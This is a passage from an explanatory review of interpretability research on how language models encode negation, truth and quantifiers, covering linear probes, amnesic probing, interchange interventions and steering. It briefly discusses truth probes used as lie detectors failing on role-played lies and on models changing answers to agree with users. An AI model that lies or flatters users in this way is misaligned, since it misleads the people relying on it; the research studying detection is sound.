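| Mean difference, affirmative cities | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Mean difference, affirmative and negated cities | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression, affirmative and negated cities | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| CCS, affirmative and negated cities | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Mean difference, probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The effects are large, but the model judged only affirmative statements. A direction for close association would also have worked on those statements, and the direction for probable text nearly did. So the experiment doesn't show that the model uses a truth direction when it evaluates a sentence with "not".

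### A general and a polarity-sensitive direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the idea of two overlapping features into a formula. Let *τ* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The hidden state at the final period is then approximately

*h* ≈ *μ* + *τ* **t**_G + *τp* **t**_P

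Here *μ* is the average hidden state for statements with the same topic and polarity. The general truth direction **t**_G points from false to true in both affirmative and negated sentences. The polarity-sensitive direction **t**_P points from false to true in affirmative sentences but from true to false in negated ones. Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares, minimizing the squared difference between the formula and the real hidden states.

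The product *τp* is +1 exactly when the statement would be true without the "not". So **t**_P carries the truth of the statement without the "not", and **t**_G carries the truth of the whole sentence, including any negation.

For example, let *μ* be zero, **t**_G = (1, 0) and **t**_P = (0, 2). A mean-difference probe trained only on affirmative sentences gets weights proportional to (1, 2), and one trained on both affirmative and negated sentences gets weights proportional to (1, 0).

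| Statement | *τ* | *p* | Hidden state | Score, affirmative training | Score, training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The first probe classifies both affirmative sentences correctly and both negated ones backward, because *τ* and *τp* were always equal in its training data. When the training data includes both kinds of sentence, the second coordinate is 2 for one true sentence and −2 for the other, so it averages to zero and only **t**_G remains.

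The repair works only if the training data contains enough negated sentences. At 3%, the share in Levinstein and Herrmann's second experiment, the mean-difference probe in this example still scores "Paris is not in Japan" at about −2.8. The score becomes positive only when the share exceeds 37.5%. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were nonlinear and did improve somewhat, so the example is only a rough guide to their results.

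In general, an affirmative-only mean-difference probe has the direction **t**_G + **t**_P, and a true negated statement differs from its mean by **t**_G − **t**_P. Its score is therefore

(**t**_G − **t**_P) · (**t**_G + **t**_P) = |**t**_G|² − |**t**_P|²

The probe classifies negated sentences backward if **t**_P is longer than **t**_G, at chance if the two are equally long, and correctly if **t**_G is longer. This would also explain why Marks and Tegmark saw opposite, perpendicular and then matching directions in successively higher layers.

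Bürger and colleagues worked mainly with layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and statements on six topics. When they fitted the directions on five topics and tested them on the sixth, **t**_G classified both affirmative and negated statements with high accuracy. The accuracy of **t**_P was high for affirmative statements and close to zero for negated ones, as the formula predicts. They then built a classifier, TTPD, from **t**_G and a separate direction for polarity, which adjusts the threshold between true and false. The table compares its accuracy in percent with that of two other probes that had also seen both kinds of sentence:

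| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen topics, affirmative and negated | 93.9 | 94.5 | 82.3 |
| Sentences with "and" or "or" | 75.1 | 70.2 | 69.7 |
| Lies and honest replies in role play | 95 | 79 | 73 |

Plain logistic regression did as well as TTPD on unseen topics. Balanced training data was enough to fix the failure on negated sentences, and the two-direction formula mainly helps explain that failure. TTPD did much better on the role-play test, but that test had only 104 replies.

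The scores near 94% in the first row are good evidence that the model combines the truth of the content with the polarity in its hidden states. If the hidden states contained only those two features, each along its own direction, no linear probe could get more than 75% right on a balanced set. The sentences don't test scope, though. Each has one clause and at most one "not", so a model that reversed the truth value whenever "not" appeared would do just as well.

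A linear probe can classify sentences with "and" and "or" even if the model never combines the two truth values. The probe only has to add them and apply a high threshold for "and" or a low one for "or". Bürger and colleagues made each half of an "and" sentence true with probability 1/√2, so that 50% of the full sentences were true. A probe that added the two truth values and guessed whenever exactly one half was true would get about 79% of these sentences right. TTPD's average accuracy of 75.1% over "and" and "or" is therefore no evidence that the model applies either operator.

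### The exclusive-or objection

The product *τp* is the exclusive or (XOR) of truth and negation. If a model represents that combination, it may represent many others, such as the XOR of truth and being in French. Bürger and colleagues trained only on English sentences, where this feature would always match truth. Their **t**_G might therefore mix a truly general direction with a French-sensitive one, just as the affirmative-only direction was a mixture of **t**_G and **t**_P. It could then fail on French sentences in the same way that the affirmative-only direction fails on negated ones. Adding negated sentences to the training data fixes one such mixture, but nobody can vary every property that a model might combine with truth.

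**t**_G has already worked on new topics, new types of sentence and role-play lies, so any hidden mixture can't be too harmful in those cases, though it could still cause failures elsewhere. More generally, models probably encode most such combinations more weakly than basic features, too weakly to reverse a probe's answers. A commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* expects this because most of the combinations are useless or arise by accident.

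Negation is an exception, because **t**_P is not weak. Unlike most such combinations, this one is probably useful to the model.

Which feature counts as basic also matters. In the sentence's meaning, "not" applies to the content, so the basic feature is the truth of the content, which **t**_P carries. The truth of the whole sentence is then the XOR of the content's truth and the polarity. If **t**_G turns out to be a product of content and polarity, it can still represent negation, because negation requires computing this product. It would still be a problem for using **t**_G as a lie detector, because a lie detector has to work for every language, speaker and situation.

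### What changes from layer to layer

If a model processes the content of a sentence before applying "not", **t**_P should become strong in earlier layers than **t**_G. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found this order. They used AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 0 means every false statement scores above every true one. From layer 4, probes trained on affirmative sentences about cities were nearly perfect on other affirmative sentences about cities, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both affirmative and negated sentences.

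The lengths of the two directions changed accordingly. At layer 7, **t**_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and **t**_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, **t**_G explained more than **t**_P, whose share was falling. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the computation, not a fixed property of how models represent truth.

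They also say that the early probes mainly capture polarity, which can't be quite right because the probes' training sentences were all affirmative. **t**_P separates those sentences by whether the city is in the country, and the early layers are better described as containing the content before "not" has taken effect. The sequence fits a model that composes the sentence's truth value in two steps, but it would also fit two separate processes, one slower than the other.

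Probes trained on affirmative statements transfer better to negated ones in larger models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this transfer on six topics. It succeeded on none of them in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is lenient. They also used only one layer per model, and the results of Poulis and colleagues suggest that a weaker model might pass at a later layer. The pattern came from the models' training rather than from the probes, since the probes scored 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.50 to 0.58 on a version with random weights.

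By late 2026, researchers were using Bürger and colleagues' method as a ready-made tool. *Social Priors* (2026) fits **t**_G on four sets of 354 statements in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B and reports an AUROC of 1.0 on affirmative and negated statements separately. Linear probes now routinely recover the truth value of simple factual sentences with a single "not" in models of this size.

### Counting, instructions and other limits

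The phrase closest to a quantifier in this work is "exactly two". Poulis and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". Probes trained on these sentences reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on new ones. Probes trained on a version with only two cities were nearly perfect on that version but scored 0.57 on lists of five. With two cities, a model can check whether both are in the country, as it would for a sentence with "and". Accuracy dropped once the list had three cities and the model had to count.

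This may be a limit of the models, which had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, rather than of truth directions. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer the questions. The longer lists also make longer sentences. None of these studies tests "every", "some" or "no". Pairs such as "Every city on this list is in Germany" and "Not every city on this list is in Germany" would show whether the reversal works when "not" applies to a quantifier.

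The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the original in many layers. With the question but without "Answer:", it stayed close to the original. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, explain such differences by proposing that models have truth directions of varying generality. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about fiction, worked on the others but did little better than chance at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. A probe's failure to transfer, as in the early work on negation, therefore doesn't show that a general direction is missing.

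Truth probes can also fail when a model plays a character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight earlier probes it tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. Bürger, a co-author, and his colleagues call for training data in which truth doesn't correlate with other features, which is the same fix that worked for "not" but applied to many more properties.

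### A correct reading and a wrong answer

Even a probe that passes the negation test may detect information the model doesn't use. Ying and colleagues found that steering along their domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a similar gap for negation itself. He compared six open-weight base models, trained only to predict text, with versions post-trained as assistants. Linear probes recovered the truth of statements with and without "not" almost perfectly in every model. Yet several base models answered poorly when asked whether negated statements were true, and post-training fixed this.

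Laubrock copied hidden states between the base and post-trained versions of four models to find where post-training improved their answers on negated statements. From the middle layers on, the improvement came from the tokens after the statement, which contain the question and where the model prepares its answer. In earlier layers, the hidden states of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models. Several base models had therefore already computed how "not" changes the statement but did not use the result in their answers. Judged by the probes alone, both versions would have seemed equally good at negation.

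## Removing and swapping features in models trained for inference

To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers change the hidden states and see whether the answer changes. They first tried this for negation and monotonicity between 2020 and 2023, on BERT, RoBERTa and similar models trained on NLI datasets. Current models are so much better that these models' mistakes with "not" are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the same methods on large language models, removing directions from hidden states and swapping hidden states between sentences. They also still test a hypothesis from this period, that a model first computes the relation between two words and then reverses it if "not" applies to them.

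### Removing a property by repeated projection

If a model uses a property, its predictions should get worse when the property is missing from its hidden states. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test. To remove a property, they used a procedure called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe for the property on the hidden states.
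2. Subtract from each hidden state the part that the probe reads. If the probe has a single weight vector *w* of length 1, the new hidden state is *h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*, and the probe's score *w* · *h*′ is 0 for every sentence.
3. Train a new probe on the changed hidden states and subtract the part that it reads too.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

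A small example shows why one round is usually not enough. Suppose the hidden state is (2, 1) for affirmative sentences and (−2, −1) for negated ones. The first probe has weights (0.6, 0.8), so it scores 2 on affirmative sentences and −2 on negated ones. The subtraction changes the hidden states to (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). The old probe now scores 0 on both, but a new probe with weights (0.8, −0.6) separates them perfectly. This happens whenever the first probe's weights don't point exactly along the difference between the two groups.

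Any change to the hidden states might lower accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions and compared the results. In a second control, they gave the model the correct value of the property as an extra input and retrained only the last step. If accuracy recovers, the procedure probably didn't remove much besides the property.

They tested six grammatical properties in the smaller BERT, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions. BERT received the whole sentence and predicted each word from that word's own final hidden state, with 94% accuracy. The table gives percentages except in the third column.

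| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

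The result for coarse parts of speech is convincing because removing them lowered accuracy far more than removing 264 random directions, and accuracy recovered fully once the model had the correct tags again. The errors also made sense, since BERT without part-of-speech information tended to replace function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate".

Probe accuracy was practically uncorrelated with the damage. A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, but removing this information did no harm, so Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries at this stage. However, the properties in the table rank in the same order by damage as by number of directions removed. The procedure removes as many directions per round as the property has labels, so it removes far less for a property with two labels than for one with 41. Polarity and monotonicity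 also have only two labels. The conclusion also depended on the setup. When BERT had to guess a hidden word from its context, removing phrase boundaries lowered performance by 0.8 to 1.5 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 points for random directions.

The procedure removes only what a linear probe can detect, and the rest of the network may be able to reconstruct the property. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers did only 6 to 13 points worse than usual. If removing a property from an early layer has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't need the property.

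### Removing monotonicity and word relations

NLI is a good test of the method itself, because the correct label follows from known features. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) uses the NLI-XY dataset, in which the premise and hypothesis are the same sentence except for one noun phrase. The phrase in the premise can be more specific than the one in the hypothesis, more general, or unrelated to it, and the context can be upward or downward monotone. As in MoNLI, the label depends on both the relation between the phrases and the monotonicity of the context.

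Rozanova and colleagues applied the removal procedure to the hidden state that BERT and RoBERTa pass to their answer classifier. They removed the word relation, the monotonicity, a combined label with a value for each of the six combinations, and finally the correct answer. Some of the models had extra training on HELP, a dataset of monotonicity inferences. In the RoBERTa model trained on MNLI and HELP, probe accuracy fell from 81% to 40% for the word relation and from 88% to 41% for monotonicity. The table shows how much the removals changed answer accuracy, in percentage points, for this model and two others, with the accuracy before removal in parentheses.

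| Removed | RoBERTa, MNLI and HELP (80%) | RoBERTa, fine-tuned twice (80%) | RoBERTa, MNLI only (57%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word relation | +0.1 | +0.1 | +9.0 |
| Monotonicity | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Combined label | +0.3 | −1.7 | −2.3 |
| Correct answer | −1.6 | −16.5 | +0.1 |

Taken at face value, the numbers mean that the first model uses neither of the two features the answer depends on, and hardly uses the answer either. Rozanova and colleagues rightly treat this as a failure of the method. They also found no effect from removing small numbers of random directions, so comparison with random directions is uninformative for a two-label property.

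We should expect removing monotonicity to have no effect if the model has already combined it with the word relation. Suppose the final hidden state has coordinates for the word relation *r*, the monotonicity *m* and their product, and the classifier uses only the product. If each relation is equally common in upward and downward contexts, *m* by itself doesn't help predict the answer. Removing *m* then leaves the product and the answer unchanged, even if an earlier layer needed *m* to compute the product. The result for the word relation is more surprising. Unrelated words such as "computer" and "pomegranate" never give an entailment, so the answer carries some information about the relation, and removing all traces of the relation should have reduced accuracy somewhat.

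The results for the combined label and the correct answer are the hardest to explain. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the procedure removes too few directions from hidden states that contain the same information many times over. This can't be the whole explanation, because the procedure would have continued if a linear probe could still detect the remaining copies. They also describe the model's last step as linear, but a linear classifier that still gets 78% of the answers right is itself a successful linear probe for the answer. Either the last probes missed a direction, or the classifier isn't linear. RoBERTa's standard classifier contains a nonlinear step, so it may be able to use information that linear probes can't detect.

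The 9-point gain in the last column also shows that a change in accuracy doesn't directly measure how much useful information the model has lost. A model with a strong bias can improve when damage to its hidden states happens to weaken that bias.

### Keeping only the probe's directions

As a remedy, Rozanova and colleagues reversed the procedure, keeping the directions that the probes find and removing everything else. They called this mnestic probing (from the Greek word for memory, as in "amnesic"). They started with the first probe's directions, added those of later probes one round at a time, and measured the model's accuracy at each step. If the model uses a feature, accuracy should rise faster than it does when they add random directions.

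Accuracy rose steeply for the correct answer and for the combined label, and nearly as steeply for the word relation. For monotonicity, it rose only slightly faster than with random directions, so Rozanova and colleagues didn't conclude that the model uses the monotonicity directions. By the same reasoning about the product, a classifier that receives only *m* can't determine whether the answer is entailment, so accuracy should rise slowly even if the model relied on monotonicity in its earlier layers. To test monotonicity fairly, researchers would have to intervene before the model combines it with the word relation.

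Judging a feature's importance requires comparing it with many random baselines, because a single baseline could make almost any feature seem useless or essential. In some runs, keeping only three random directions matched the accuracy of the full hidden state, while in others accuracy was far lower. With so few directions left, the classifier may give nearly the same answer to every pair, so its accuracy depends on how common that answer is in the dataset.

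### Changing the sentence instead of the hidden state

A simpler way to find out whether monotonicity affects the answer is to change it in the input. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, did this with four sets of 14,000 to 26,000 changes to sentence pairs from NLI-XY. They measured the effect of each kind of change as

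effect = changes after which the model's answer is different / all changes

The ideal value is 1 for changes that should reverse the answer and 0 for changes that should not. For example, "There's a cat on the pc" entails "There's a cat on the machine". Replacing the two nouns with "tree" and "fruit tree" should change the answer, because the second noun is now the more specific one. In contrast, "There are no students yet" entails "There are no first-year students yet", and the answer should stay the same if the nouns become "people" and "women". These are the effects of changing the nouns, in percent:

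| Model and training data | Answer should change | Answer should not change |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 35.0 | 34.1 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 61.3 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa, four general NLI datasets | 68.2 | 29.4 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI and HELP | 75.4 | 27.6 |

The RoBERTa models clearly responded to the relation between the nouns. BERT seems not to have, but its result is doubtful. This BERT model scored only 77% on SNLI with two labels, whereas the one Geiger and colleagues trained scored 91% with three. In the first version of the study, *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2023), the researchers warn that they may have mixed up some labels, because models number them differently.

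They also changed the context and kept the nouns. "You can't live without fruit" doesn't entail "You can't live without strawberries", but "All fruit study English" does entail "All strawberries study English", even though the sentences are odd. RoBERTa trained on MNLI was the least sensitive of the eight models to such changes. It changed its answer slightly less often when the new context had the opposite monotonicity than when it had the same one. Training on four general datasets didn't help. Training on HELP made the model one of the two most sensitive, but it also lowered the model's two-label accuracy on MNLI from 94% to 67%.

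RoBERTa trained on MNLI also ranked among the most robust models when a change of context shouldn't affect the answer. But this is because changing the context rarely affects its answer, even when it should. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that such models label a pair entailment whenever the second noun is more general than the first.

In RoBERTa trained on MNLI, a linear probe identified the monotonicity of the context with 75% accuracy, compared with 48% after the feature was removed. The model's final hidden state thus contained information about monotonicity that had little effect on its answers. For word relations, training on HELP raised the model's sensitivity to changes in the relation from 61% to 75%, but probe accuracy barely changed, from 80% to 81%.

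Changing a model's input sentences can't show where the model stores a feature or how it combines that feature with others. A model might respond to a new context because of the context's monotonicity or because the new words happen to be associated with a label. Comparing changes that should affect the model's prediction with changes that shouldn't helps distinguish these explanations, but it doesn't reveal the steps between input and prediction.

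### Interchange interventions

To test such steps, researchers replace a hidden state with one that the model computed for another input. This is an interchange intervention. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two numbers, stores the result at some location *L*, and then adds the third number to it. The test has four steps:

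1. Run the network on the base input, (1, 3, 5). The output is 9, and *L* should contain 1 + 3 = 4.
2. Run it on the source input, (4, 5, 6). The output is 15, and *L* should contain 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on the base input again, but replace the vector at *L* with the one from the source run.
4. Compare the output with the prediction. If the hypothesis is right, it should be 9 + 5 = 14.

Neither ordinary run produces 14. The network can reach it only by combining a value from one run with a number from the other, so the result is much more specific than a loss of accuracy. The researchers also insert a vector that the network itself produces, while a projection can create hidden states that never occur in normal use.

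Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the share of outputs that match the prediction, which they call interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). A network could add every set of three numbers correctly and still have a low IIA if it computes the sum differently from the way the hypothesis describes, for instance by adding the last two numbers first.

### How MoNLI tests negation

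Geiger and colleagues used this method in 2020 to test how BERT handles negation. They built the MoNLI dataset by hand from sentences in SNLI. In each sentence, they picked a noun and looked up more general and more specific words in WordNet, a database of word meanings. They kept a replacement only if it also occurred in SNLI's training data and fitted the sentence. Each replacement gave two sentence pairs, one in each direction, so half of the pairs are entailments and half are neutral. Of the 2,678 pairs, 1,202 have "not" applied to the noun and 1,476 have no such negation.

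The sentences and words come from SNLI, so a model trained on SNLI can't fail because of unfamiliar vocabulary. The table lists the accuracies of four models in percent. The results in the first three columns are from before Geiger and colleagues trained the models further on negated MoNLI pairs.

| Model | SNLI | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" | SNLI, after further training | MoNLI with "not", after further training |
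|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.9 | 64.6 | 22.9 | 65.9 | 95.5 |
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 73.2 | 37.9 | 74.6 | 93.5 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 | 56.9 | 96.2 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 | 90.5 | 90.0 |

BERT's score of 2.2% means it was wrong almost every time, as it would be if "not" were removed from the sentences. Only 38 pairs in SNLI have negation in both sentences, so BERT had few examples to learn from. But adding MNLI, which has about 18,000 such pairs, hardly changed the results. Hossain and colleagues later found that negation often makes no difference to the labels in MNLI.

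For the further training, Geiger and colleagues split the negated pairs so that the test nouns, such as "dog" and "building", never occurred in the training pairs, which used nouns such as "person", "food" and "tree". All four models scored at least 90%, which they couldn't have done by memorizing the label for each noun pair. However, the test had only 200 pairs, and 152 of them involved "dog" or "building".

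Every pair in the further training and the test was negated, so a model could have passed by reversing every word relation, whether or not the sentences contained "not". BERT's SNLI score hardly changed after the further training, which is some evidence that it didn't do this. The other models did much worse on SNLI afterward, so they may have learned a cruder rule. BERT scored 96.7% without any training on SNLI, but only 62.3% without its original training on ordinary text. It had therefore learned most of what it needed to know about the words before any training on inference.

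### What the probes found and what the swaps found

If BERT solves MoNLI by the simple procedure of reversing the word relation whenever there is a "not", it must store the relation somewhere before it takes the negation into account. Geiger and colleagues looked for the relation in 36 hidden states, those of the two nouns and a special token at the start of the input at each of the 12 layers.

Linear probes were first trained to predict the word relation and the final answer. They predicted the relation well in 34 of the 36 places and the answer in 32, with scores well above those for random labels. The exceptions were all at the special token in the first four layers. This suggests that BERT might compute the relation before the answer, but the results hardly narrow down where BERT stores either.

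Some of these probes probably relied on a shortcut. For example, "pugs" is usually the more specific noun in a pair and "animals" the more general one, so a probe can often guess the relation from one noun. The random labels can't reveal this because Geiger and colleagues assigned them separately to each sentence pair rather than to each noun. They also trained and evaluated the probes on all of MoNLI, with no held-out test pairs.

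Swapping can distinguish between possibilities that the probes can't. Suppose the base pair is "The man did not plant trees" and "The man did not plant elms", for which the correct answer is entailment. The researcher replaces the hidden state of "elms" with the hidden state of the second noun from an affirmative source pair. The result should depend on what the hidden state contains:

| Nouns in the source pair | If it contains the word relation | If it contains the final answer | If it contains only the noun |
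|---|---|---|---|
| pugs, dogs | neutral | entailment | neutral |
| dogs, pugs | entailment | neutral | neutral |

In the first row, the inserted relation is from specific to general. The negation in the base pair reverses it, so the answer becomes neutral. But the answer would also become neutral if the model compared "trees" with "dogs" and treated them as unrelated. The second row is more informative, because only a stored word relation predicts that the answer will still be entailment. In that case, the model combines the relation from the source sentence with the negation from the base sentence.

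Geiger and colleagues couldn't test every pair of examples in all 36 places, so they tried a random sample of swaps in each. The most promising place was the hidden state of the second noun at layer 3. They ran about 7 million swaps there, one for each ordered pair of examples in MoNLI. They then looked for groups of examples in which every swap between two members had the predicted result. The largest groups they found had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples.

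These groups are far larger than chance would produce. If each swap made the answer random, the expected number of groups with more than 20 members would be less than one hundred-millionth. But this baseline is easy to beat, because even if the swaps had no effect, the predictions would be correct whenever two examples had the same word relation, and a group of 1,339 examples would pass. Geiger and colleagues therefore accepted only groups in which some swaps changed the answer, and they report that many swaps did so in each of the four groups. The balance of word relations within a group still matters, because a group with mostly one relation is easier to find.

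The four groups together contain 245 examples, about 9% of MoNLI. The largest covers only 13 of the 69 nouns used to group the examples, and these nouns are related in meaning. So BERT seems to follow the procedure only for some kinds of nouns, although its test scores suggest a general rule. Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT "partially" embeds a theory of word relations and negation. This description is fair, but the probes give a very different impression, since they could read the word relation for most examples almost everywhere in the model.

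BERT may still follow the procedure more widely than the test showed. It could store the relation in different places for different sentences, and the researchers ran the full test in only one place. Their search for groups was also approximate. Most importantly, they swapped entire hidden states, which contain the noun's identity and much else besides the relation between the two nouns. This other information might change the answer even if BERT stores the relation as predicted. Distributed alignment search, a later method also applied to MoNLI, avoids this by training a subspace and swapping only the part of the hidden state inside it.

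The experiment also did not test how BERT represents negation itself. The researchers swapped the word relation and left "not" in place, so the results show at most that something in BERT reverses the relation in negated sentences. They provide no evidence about scope.

### Swapping the results of quantifiers

The main causal test with quantifiers uses the dataset MQNLI (for "multiply quantified"). Each sentence has a subject, a verb and an object. The subject and object each have one of four quantifiers ("every", "not every", "some" or "no"), and the verb can be negated. Ignoring optional adjectives and adverbs, a sentence can have 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 combinations of operators, and a pair of sentences can have 1,024. A shortcut based on a few negative words would fail on many of these pairs.

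*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) treats the natural logic tree for these pairs as a causal model, with one variable for the result at each branching point. To test a variable, the researchers reduce the tree to the inputs, that variable and the output. They then look for a hidden state in the network that, when swapped, has the same effect on the output as swapping the variable.

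One of these variables is the relation between the two object phrases, including their quantifiers. Suppose the premise and hypothesis of the base pair are both "Every baker eats some bread", so the answer is entailment. The source pair is "Some pilot drives some car" and "Some pilot drives no car", in which the object phrases are opposites. Inserting the source pair's relation into the base pair should make it behave like "Every baker eats some bread" and "Every baker eats no bread". If there are any bakers, these two sentences can't both be true, so the predicted answer is contradiction.

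The same swap should have a different effect if the base sentence begins with another quantifier:

| Subject of both base sentences | Why the sentences can or can't both be true | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every baker | bakers can't all eat some bread and all eat none | contradiction |
| No baker | if no baker eats some, they all eat none | contradiction |
| Some baker | one baker may eat some and another none | neutral |
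| Not every baker | one baker may eat some and another none | neutral |

If a network's answers match all four predictions, the subject's quantifier acts on a result that the network computed separately, not just on the words of one familiar sentence. This behavior is close to what compositionality requires of a quantifier, and checking for it is a much stronger test than using a probe that distinguishes "every" from "some".

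Finding the right hidden states is the difficult part. According to Stanford AI Lab, a variable in the tree could correspond to any hidden state, part of one, or several together, so there are far too many possibilities to test. The researchers chose promising candidates using probes and estimates of how much each part of the network contributes to the output. When a swap fails, the network may lack the variable, or the researchers may have looked in the wrong place.

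Geiger, Lu and colleagues found that a BERT model trained on MQNLI reproduced parts of the tree, while a simpler baseline network reproduced none of it. They take this as evidence that BERT's representations encode the compositional structure of the sentences. This is reasonable for the variables where the swaps worked, but a partial match doesn't show that BERT computes the whole tree. BERT was also trained on artificial sentences whose labels come from computing that tree, so the result shows that a transformer can learn to process quantifiers this way but is only weak evidence that a model trained on ordinary text does.

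*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) compares two ways of training BERT on MQNLI. In one, BERT received additional sentence pairs based on the natural logic tree. Its answers were consistently excellent, but its IIA for the relation between the object phrases was very low. Here, too, the low score might mean that BERT stored the relation somewhere else.

The other method, interchange intervention training, makes the swaps during training. For each swap, the causal model supplies the correct answer, and training adjusts the network's weights to produce it. In the example with three numbers, the network would learn to output 14 when the researcher inserts the vector for 4 + 5 into its run on (1, 3, 5). With this training, BERT's accuracy on MQNLI and its IIA were both nearly perfect when the chosen location was in layer 6 or higher. Accuracy was lower when the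 location was in the first few layers, perhaps because BERT needs several layers to combine the quantifiers and nouns of both sentences. BERT's design therefore allows it to represent the relation between quantified phrases in one place and use it, but training on correct labels alone didn't reliably lead it to do so at the location the researchers chose.

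## Directions and subspaces from matched sentence pairs, and steering along them

Researchers can isolate a single operation such as negation by running a model on two sentences that differ only in that operation and subtracting one hidden state from the other. This works on ordinary language models that haven't been trained on an inference task. Researchers can then add the difference to the hidden states of new sentences, instead of swapping whole hidden states, and check whether the model treats those sentences as negated.

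### From sentence pairs to directions

For pair *i*, the difference is

*d*ᵢ = *h*(altered sentence *i*) − *h*(original sentence *i*)

The simplest summary of *n* differences is their mean:

*m* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

If the altered sentences are the negated ones, *m* is the negation direction. A mean-difference probe trained on the same pairs has *m* as its weight vector.

The mean captures only what the differences have in common. If "not" affects different sentences in different ways, a singular value decomposition (SVD) can find several directions. The first singular vector is the vector *v* of length 1 that makes this sum as large as possible:

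(*v* · *d*₁)² + (*v* · *d*₂)² + … + (*v* · *d*ₙ)²

The second singular vector does the same among all directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. The first *k* singular vectors define a subspace of rank *k*. The part of a difference *d* that lies inside it is the projection

*Pd* = (*v*₁ · *d*)*v*₁ + … + (*v*ₖ · *d*)*v*ₖ

Researchers often center the differences first, which means subtracting the mean from each of them. This can completely change the first singular vector. Suppose negation changes one hidden state by (5, 1) and another by (5, −1). The mean difference is (5, 0), and without centering the first singular vector is (1, 0), the direction that both changes share. Centering leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first singular vector becomes (0, 1), the direction in which the two changes differ, which is perpendicular to the shared direction.

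Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden states while the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

If *v* is a negation direction, a positive *α* should make the model treat an affirmative sentence as negated, and a negative *α* should do the reverse. As with removal, researchers compare the effect with that of random directions, which here have the same length as *v*.

Steering adds the same vector to every sentence, so it should work best when the operation is close to a constant shift. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) found that steering Llama-2-7B-Chat was more reliable for behaviors where the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. The study used 36 datasets about an assistant's behavior and personality.

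For negation, the differences largely agree. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with versions containing "not". At layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, the differences at the last token had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with their mean, even though the questions had different answers. Subtracting the mean difference at that token restored the original answer, such as "Madrid", in at most 48.6% of cases. Part of the effect of "not" is therefore a shift that hardly depends on the content.

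### Six operations in four models

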